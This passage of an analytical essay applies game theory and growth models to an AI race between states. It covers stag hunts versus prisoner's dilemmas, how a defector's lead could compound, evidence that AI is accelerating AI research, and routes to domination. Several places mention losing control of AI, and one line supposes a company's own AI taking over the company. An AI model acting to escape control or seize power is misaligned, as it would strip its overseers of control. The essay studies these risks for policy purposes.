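The leader could also lose control of its system, and a system that could defeat every other military could also defeat the state that built it. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the lead growing and could copy the work or interfere with it, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. But a fast jump leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old methods may not work on a much more capable system.

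The third danger is political, because whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

All three dangers lower T. The arguments about war and loss of control are strong if one accepts their premises. The political argument is weaker because a loss for citizens may be a gain for the people in charge, and a government that already concentrates power has less to fear. If this danger lowers T only for a democracy, its rival still races.

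Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting stag hunt with payoffs of 2 for T, 10 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S. By the formula for required confidence, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. They conclude that even far-from-perfect verification could support an agreement.

Another example in their paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence.

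The two figures differ because, in the first example, holding back alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. A decisive advantage makes both winning and losing more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think T is below R, but they don't show that a little trust would be enough.

### Changing the payoffs one at a time

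Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is no longer dominant |
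| Cooperation has further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

For the first revision, they list several catastrophes that could follow even if AI did what its users intended, including deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They also answer the claim that safety research depends on fast progress. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

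This is a good argument, but lowering P ends a prisoner's dilemma only if P falls below S. T should fall as well, since a state racing alone also cuts corners. If T fell by 1 in the first step, racing would stop being dominant at that step.

The second revision lowers T because a small lead may not let a state dominate a rival that can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI development has no clear finish line, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest is not a race and would not be worth running if it were one.

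If winning does not bring domination, losing is also less bad, so S should rise when T falls, which strengthens the case for restraint. In RAND's example with *c* at 3, halving the first-mover advantage from 8 to 4 lowers the confidence a state needs from 53% to 27%.

The third revision turns the game into a stag hunt. Without it, T and R are equal, and a state would expect to lose by holding back unless it were certain that its rival would hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R because cooperating states could do safety research together, verify each other's conduct and enforce common rules. Babic and Wong, in Fortune, find similar gains in trade and in avoiding mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

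Some of these gains do not belong in R. Rivals could share some safety research while racing, which would raise P too. Enforcement works mainly by punishing a defector, which lowers T. Those who think states cannot agree doubt that verification and enforcement would work, so this step is partly circular.

### How much worse is extinction than defeat?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers Ash with a model in which restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning with a controllable system, which is also what the loser loses. Let D be the harm if the winner loses control, and *d* the probability that it does. If both states race, each is equally likely to win, so their possible gains and losses from the contest cancel out:

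- T = (1 − *d*)W − *d*D
- R = 0
- P = −*d*D
- S = −(1 − *d*)W − *d*D

T falls below R when *d* is greater than W/(W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay concludes that an agreement is feasible once the risk reaches the threshold. But, as in RAND's model, a state at the threshold would have to be certain that its rival would also hold back. In general, the confidence required is (1 − *d*)W/(*d*D). If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 20% risk needs 44% confidence. At a 10% risk, catastrophe would have to be 18 times as bad for the required confidence to fall to 50%.

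The researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She describes a game in which a state loses 1 by building AI and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. If AI is safe, this is an ordinary arms race. If AI always destroys everything, neither state has any reason to build it. When the chance of destruction is 50%, T is −1, R is 0, P is −6 and S is −10, which is a stag hunt. A state would then need to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

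With Grace's numbers, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 45%. The threshold is so high because extinction counts as a loss of 10 for a state, the same as conquest. Grace says the numbers are made up for illustration, but they show that the threshold depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than conquest. A government that cares above all about its own survival might consider the two equally bad. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

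*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also says that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is true in its model because nobody loses when both states stop. In RAND's model, restraint means a slower race that one state still wins, so fear of losing can make racing the dominant strategy, as it did when coming second was worth −40. An agreement to halt development would therefore remove this motive for racing, but an agreement to slow down would not.

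Even when states have the option to halt, fear of losing makes it harder for them to trust each other. Suppose the gain from winning (W) is 1, the harm from a catastrophe (D) is 9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the confidence a state needs that its rival will halt rises from 44% to 80%.

States that halt also give up the benefits of AI. If a state loses only 0.2 by losing the race and the risk is 2%, each state gets about 0.2 if both race and 0 if both halt. This game is called deadlock. Neither state wants an agreement to halt, because both expect to do better by racing.

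Grace also challenges the assumption that a state should race if its rival does. In one of her models, the rival spends everything on speed, and the state's safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the state. The state does best to spend everything on safety. This leaves it no chance of winning but makes the likely winner safer, so S is above P. But the example assumes that the rival will use the research and that its victory would be nearly as good as the state's own. Aschenbrenner and Ash would reject the second assumption.

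The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Because a state can choose only its own conduct, this holds only if T is below R, as in a stag hunt. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that states can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. Such checks could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would have to come with penalties. Wagman proposes both shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that a pact would not depend on trust.

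### When one government doubts the danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares loss of control to nuclear retaliation, since both can make moving first too dangerous. But loss of control comes from a state's own AI system, not from an enemy with visible weapons, and it deters only a government that expects it.

Suppose again that W is 1 and D is 9. State A thinks the risk of losing control is 20%, and State B thinks it is 5%. State B expects 0.5 from racing alone and 0 from a halt, so it races whatever State A does. State A then expects −1.8 if it races too and −2.6 if it holds back, so it also races. As in RAND's model, one unworried government is enough to start the race.

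State B still does worse under mutual racing, which it values at −0.45, than it would under a halt. It therefore has a reason to accept an agreement with penalties that bind both sides, but not one that relies on trust.

Two worried governments can also end up racing. If both put the risk at 20%, each needs to be 44% confident that the other will hold back, so it will race if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that the other is unworried. Even a government that knows the other is worried may race if it suspects the other doesn't know that it is worried too. Each government therefore has to convince the other that it sees the danger.

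Some evidence suggests that concern is widespread. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more, and that President Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. In a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, which Grace described in TIME in 2023, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

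Governments' views matter more here than those of researchers and executives. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes how incidents and warnings brought the risk of self-improving AI into public debate, but he thinks competing incentives in the industry could make a slowdown unlikely. This evidence doesn't show what probability either government would assign to a catastrophe, or how it would weigh one against defeat.

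Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races may persuade others that winning is decisive, and so create the race it feared. A US congressional commission recommended building AGI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Mateusz, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, cites a journalist's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

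Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares states to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Their hurry isn't evidence that the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers. Likewise, a state that races reveals what it thinks T is worth, and it may be wrong. Its rival may still have to race in response, since P can exceed S even when the race began by mistake. Grace accepts that holding back may not make sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, but also recommends talking to that opponent. If AI is a bad bet for whoever builds it, good information could prevent much of the racing that a treaty would aim to prevent.

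### When states care about their relative position

In the payoffs so far, each state cares about its rival's success only when that success affects its own welfare. A state may also value being ahead in itself. An arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms, as Mateusz points out, and still give one more power over the other.

We can represent this by subtracting a fraction *k* of the rival's payoff from each state's own. The table shows the result for RAND's stag hunt, where *c* is 3.

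| Weight on rival's payoff (*k*) | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt, 53% confidence needed |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Stag hunt, 80% confidence needed |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | −3.2 | Pure conflict |

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *k* passes about 0.3. Mutual restraint benefits the rival as much as the state itself, so a state that dislikes its rival's gains values restraint less. Racing while the rival holds back hurts the rival, and such a state counts that harm as a benefit. As with beliefs about the danger, one such state is enough to start a race.

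A larger shared danger makes this less likely. With *c* at 16, *k* would have to exceed 0.82. The shared danger drops out only at *k* = 1, because a catastrophe that hurts both states equally leaves their relative position unchanged. It is hard to imagine a government being indifferent to its own destruction as long as its rival was destroyed too.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than supremacy. Such a state fears a stronger rival because of what the rival might do to it, and a low value of S already accounts for this fear. Adding a weight for relative position would count the fear twice. American leaders' language does not show which motive they have. When Trump says he wants to stay ahead of China, he may want security, supremacy or both.

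A state that wants to stay ahead could still accept some limits. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American aim of keeping a general technological lead over China, and they think the United States could pursue that aim without the race. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave the leader's other advantages in place. That would make the ban less attractive to a trailing state that cared about its rank, since superintelligence might be its best chance of overtaking the leader.

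## How could one defector's lead grow until it dominated the rest?

To dominate the others, a defector needs a lead that keeps growing and a way to turn it into power over them. Whether the lead grows depends on how a state's pace of progress changes as its capability rises.

### When growth speeds up with size

Suppose a single number measures a state's AI capability, including the compute and economy behind it. State A starts at 1.2 and State B at 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, State A stays exactly 20% ahead, even after both have grown a thousandfold.

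A lead compounds if more capable states have higher percentage growth rates, for instance because their AI helps build better AI. The simplest equation with this property is dy/dt = y², where *y* is a state's capability and *t* is time in arbitrary units. A state that is twice as capable has twice the percentage growth rate. A state that starts with capability y₀ reaches y₀/(1 − y₀t) at time *t*.

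| Time | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

State A ends up six times as large as State B, but State B never falls further behind in time. State B needs one sixth of a time unit to grow from 1 to 1.2, and it reaches 30 one sixth of a unit after State A does. The gap in size widens because State A grows by more and more during a delay of the same length.

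A lead shrinks if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. With dy/dt = √y, percentage growth slows as a state gets larger, so State A's lead falls from 20% to about 3% by time 10.

The squared equation can't hold for long, since it gives State A an infinite size at time 0.83. A real state would first run short of chips, electricity or ideas. If both states hit the same limit, State B reaches it one sixth of a time unit after State A, and the lead disappears. State A therefore has to use its lead before then or find a way to make it permanent.

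### A coalition that stands still

Suppose that a coalition with a combined size of 4 stops developing AI, while a defector of size 1 continues under the squared equation. The defector takes until time 0.75 to catch up, but only another 0.225 to reach 40, ten times the coalition's size.

If the coalition restarts at time 0.5, the defector has only reached 2. The coalition is still larger, so it grows faster, and by time 0.7 it has reached 20 while the defector is at 3.3. If the coalition waits until time 0.8, the defector has already passed it and is at 5. By time 0.98 the defector has reached 50 and the coalition 14.

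The restart at time 0.5 works only if the members pool their research and compute. If four states of size 1 restart separately, each faces a rival twice its size. The defector overtakes their combined size at time 0.83. At time 0.975, the defector's size is 40 and each member's is 1.9.

This defector started no stronger than any single member, and each of the four would have kept level with it if they had never held back. It dominates because they stopped, waited and then worked separately. Without pooling, even a short delay is eventually enough for the defector to dominate. If the members restart at time 0.1, the defector is twice the size of each by time 0.9.

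A pooled coalition can also slow down instead of stopping. At a quarter of full speed, a coalition of size 4 keeps exactly its fourfold advantage over the defector, because its size makes up for its slower pace. Above that speed, its advantage grows. A slowdown is therefore much safer against defectors than a halt, but a slower race still has a winner, so the fear of losing remains.

With ordinary exponential growth, the danger is milder. A defector growing at a rate of 1 would catch up with the halted coalition at time 1.39. If the coalition restarted at time 2, the defector would be 1.8 times as large, and that ratio would stay constant.

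### Leads in ideas and leads in time

One defender of the domination argument confused falling behind in size with falling behind in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could become dominant without any sudden jump in capability. Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to completely dominate the world.

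Kokotajlo started from a forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power with a 30-year lead in that era could have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships. If progress were that much faster, a lead of 3 years, or perhaps only 4 months, would give the same advantage. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

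Kokotajlo also thought that the leader could keep its lead. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or hoard them for its own use. The project with the largest hoard advances fastest, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. Leaks would help rivals less than in the past, because research would become 10 to 100 times faster but spies would not. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

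*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the argument because it rested on confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project is 300 ideas ahead and the field produces 100 ideas a year, its rivals need three years to catch up. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300-idea lead lasts less than four months.

Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind, just as State B is always one sixth of a unit behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly. He thinks keeping a 3-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have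 been in the twentieth century.

His correction weakens the case that a leader in an open race will come to dominate. It weakens that case much less when the other states are in a coalition that has stopped making discoveries, because the defector then makes nearly all of them and its lead, measured in time, grows by a month every month.

Kokotajlo still thought that a 30-year lead would once have been decisive, and that a single company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. In his original essay, he also argued that AI progress is harder to share among allies than trade is, because it depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. This is a reason to doubt that a coalition could pool its work.

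### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson examines a peaceful route to domination in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, so their relative sizes have changed little. AGI and advanced robots could change this by letting a country turn output into more workers, who then produce more output. In Davidson's model, which uses the same kind of squared equation, the largest economy grows until it produces more than 99% of world output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

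He then considers trade, which means comparing trading blocs instead of single countries. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country could use AGI and the others traded with one another, together they would produce the other 75% and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could pass this mark by leading on AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

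This condition helps a coalition facing a defector. A bloc that has most of the world's output, keeps growing and trades within itself will outgrow a state outside it. Davidson's argument favours a lone defector only if its AI lead takes it past half of world output, or if the coalition stops growing for long enough to lose its advantage.

No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips need machines, materials and skills from many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make them alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that still had more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others. If its output later doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also use the threat of a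 break to get better terms of trade.

Davidson takes the spread of technology to rivals more seriously than the other objections he considers. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce when it announced its o1 model with a graph showing that performance rose with the amount of computation at the time of use. Customers who buy access to a model can also train other models on its output.

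AGI might spread even more widely than earlier technologies. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. To hold other countries back, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich.

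Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He thinks a bloc led by the United States that excluded authoritarian countries would be most likely to make that effort, though a small group that had seized power could also do so. Members of a bloc might also hesitate because if 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

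He also asks how a temporary lead could become permanent through claims on resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share after its technological lead had ended. It's less clear that a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything.

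Davidson thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. If it acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, it would have to double that stock every month to reach $512 trillion and exceed the roughly $400 trillion elsewhere. He estimated about one doubling a year after AGI, although he later thought faster growth more plausible. A national defector would also have to build physical industry unusually fast to dominate within months, because other countries could still trade and copy.

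### How feedback can widen a gap

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how a lead in one area can feed a lead in another, whereas Davidson argues mainly from total output. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't close it soon enough to matter. In the model, a leading bloc and a follower compete on the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The model assumes that AGI can do any human job.

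Leads shrink as followers copy and catch up, but several kinds of feedback can widen them:

- Better AI speeds up the building of better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.
- Wider deployment provides experience that improves AI, and better AI leads to wider deployment. He calls this a development flywheel.
- A richer leader buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, better AI and higher income.

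A defector's leads in quality and deployment can reinforce each other and grow without an intelligence explosion. Let λx and λz be the yearly rates at which the leads in quality and deployment, respectively, would change on their own, with negative values if they shrink. Let β measure how much a lead in deployment adds to the lead in quality, and ρ how much a lead in quality adds to the lead in deployment. When hardware is plentiful and both leads would otherwise shrink, the gap widens if βρ is greater than λxλz.

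In one of Sytsma's examples, both leads shrink at 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The gap widens because the product of β and ρ (0.81) is much greater than the product of the two shrink rates (0.04). In his "scaling wall" example, both leads shrink at 25%, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The two blocs converge because the product of β and ρ (0.005) is less than the product of the shrink rates (0.0625).

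Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs. In the flywheel example, the gap doubles about once a year while hardware is plentiful. A 10% income lead would become 21% after one year, 46% after two and about 21-fold after five. Once hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more only as fast as it adds chips and data centres. With Sytsma's values for hardware, the gap then doubles only every four and a half years. A 10% lead would take about 25 years to become a hundredfold one, compared with five or six years if hardware stayed plentiful.

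No one knows how large these effects are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing most values at random from wide ranges and giving the leader an initial advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader investing 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year.

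| Initial advantage | Investment responds | Blocs converge | 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 58% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap tends to widen, but it makes an extreme gap more common. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening, but by year 20 the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

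So many runs produced extreme gaps in large part because of the ranges Sytsma chose. In the model, an intelligence explosion occurs when λx is above zero. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of all runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Nearly four fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the others. As a result, 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had an intelligence explosion. The simulations show that an intelligence explosion would usually be decisive in this model, but they provide very little evidence about how likely one is.

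Only 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, 80 of them through reinvestment in hardware and two through a flywheel. According to Sytsma's summary of his work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest run took about three years.

The follower has much better prospects if the lead comes from investment rather than from an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested a strong denial policy, in which the follower restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research once the leader is five times richer. This policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A weaker policy of limiting the leader's foreign markets worked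 in 19% of the cases without an explosion and 1% of the cases with one.

The model has only two blocs and leaves out loss of control, changing alliances and most political responses, each of which could matter to a defector. Loss of control could turn the defector's lead into a disaster for everyone, and an alliance could cut it off from the suppliers it needs.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

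An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research more and more as it improves. The best evidence that AI already provides some speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to its internal data. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's researchers believe AI is now the main reason for the faster pace.

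The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He also notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot see most of the reasons for the conclusion. The researchers write that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

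Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capability depends on both the compute used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If compute growth has not changed, efficiency must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since the easiest improvements come first, she guesses the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

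She writes that this pace, extrapolated naively, could lead to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, compute limits research so strongly that a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work only doubles overall progress. If compute for experiments stayed the same, even a hundredfold speed-up would make efficiency improve only ten times as fast. A state that defected with few spare chips would reach this limit sooner than one with many.

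OpenAI has published another sign of acceleration in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

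The data don't show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at once. If so, the faster pace should end when the backlog does, and it would be a poor guide to what a defector could achieve by continuing alone.

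Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader indexes of capability did not show the same break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

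METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

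Time horizons are growing very fast, but with a constant doubling time the growth is only exponential. A developer three months behind the leader has a time horizon about 56% as long, and if it stays three months behind, its time horizon will still be 56% as long a year later. For the ratio to widen, the leader's doubling time has to keep shrinking, or the follower has to fall further behind in time.

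*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. If AI speeds up some parts of the work far more than others, people will spend more of their time on the other parts, which will increasingly limit how fast the research can go.

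Poor judgment may limit how much AI can speed up AI research, and so how fast a defector's lead grows. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. A choice of research direction can't be checked as quickly, so an AI that writes code ten times faster may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run next.

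Forecasters have nevertheless moved towards expecting an early intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

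The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that anyone's lead is compounding. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI in their research, and if all the leading developers speed up together, their relative positions may not change. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has even narrowed, as Asia Society reported.

A short lead may matter more than it used to. If the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before. If the coalition has stopped development, a defector also needs only half as long to gain a given lead over it.

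### What could slow a runaway lead

An intelligence explosion in software would still leave a defector short of hardware. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring a chip factory into operation and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. AI might shorten these times, but builders would still have to pour concrete, connect power lines and get machines from suppliers, some of which are in coalition countries. A defector could avoid the wait only by using chips it already had.

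Institutions may also slow the growth of a defector's lead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. If they are right, a defector could have much better AI than its rivals and still wait years for its factories, hospitals and ministries to make full use of it.

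Slow adoption weakens the economic routes most, because Sytsma's flywheel and his hardware loop both depend on deployment. It does less to limit uses that need only a small organisation. An AI company could use a better model in its own research within days, and an intelligence agency could use one for cyberattacks long before most businesses had changed how they work.

Once a coalition has stopped developing AI, copying a defector's methods helps its members only if they later restart. A defector working in secret also publishes less for them to copy, and it can still read what the coalition has already published.

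### From a lead to power over others

Greater capability gives a state power over others only if they can't resist it. Kokotajlo compares countries' military strength using Elo ratings, a system from chess. A state rated 400 points above its opponent would have about a 90% chance of winning a war. He suggests that the Germany of 1939 would have had this kind of advantage over the whole world of 1910, when no country had nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed state, an attacker with the same advantage would still face a 10% chance of losing cities to retaliation.

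To disarm such a state, a defector would have to destroy its missiles, bombers and submarines almost at once, intercept whatever survived, or disable the chain of command before anyone could order a launch. Suppose the state has 100 warheads and the defector has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that none gets through is only 37%. To be 95% sure of stopping them all, the defector would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one.

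The chances wouldn't be independent in practice. A single flaw in a rival's command network might disable its whole force at once, while a backup the attacker didn't know about might save most of it. An AI far better than people at finding such flaws could make it more likely that the whole force is disabled. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the real attack, and its rival could add backups, hide more weapons or prepare to launch sooner. These obstacles support James Fearon's doubt that AGI would provide a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power, though they don't rule out that superintelligence could.

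A country could still dominate nuclear-armed rivals economically, because nuclear weapons can deter an invasion but can't stop another country's economy from growing. Economic domination is slower than military domination, though, and doesn't necessarily give the leader control over other governments. The United States has an economy hundreds of times the size of North Korea's but can't dictate to the North Korean government. Sytsma therefore distinguishes economic from coercive dominance and leaves open whether one would lead to the other.

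A leader could still turn wealth into military power over time. With 100 times its rival's income, it could afford missile defences, submarine-hunting drones and bunkers on a scale the rival couldn't match. But becoming that rich would take years, and a rival that saw it happening might attack first, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

A defector might also gain control of a government from within. In his review, Kokotajlo says he had imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war. The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first. Nuclear weapons offer no defence against this kind of takeover. Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, doubted that a company could gain a decisive advantage, but agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

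How quickly a coalition would have to respond depends on how the defector could come to dominate. If a few months with superintelligence were enough to disable every rival's nuclear forces, the defector would need only a brief lead, and a coalition that had stopped developing AI might not have time to respond. If domination required outproducing the rest of the world, the defector would have to stay ahead for years while other countries copied its technology, restricted its supplies and resumed their own development.

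## Does an agreement need every country?

Most of the models so far have two states, but the world has almost 200. Anyone who says an AI agreement would need all of them is making an assumption about how different states' efforts combine.

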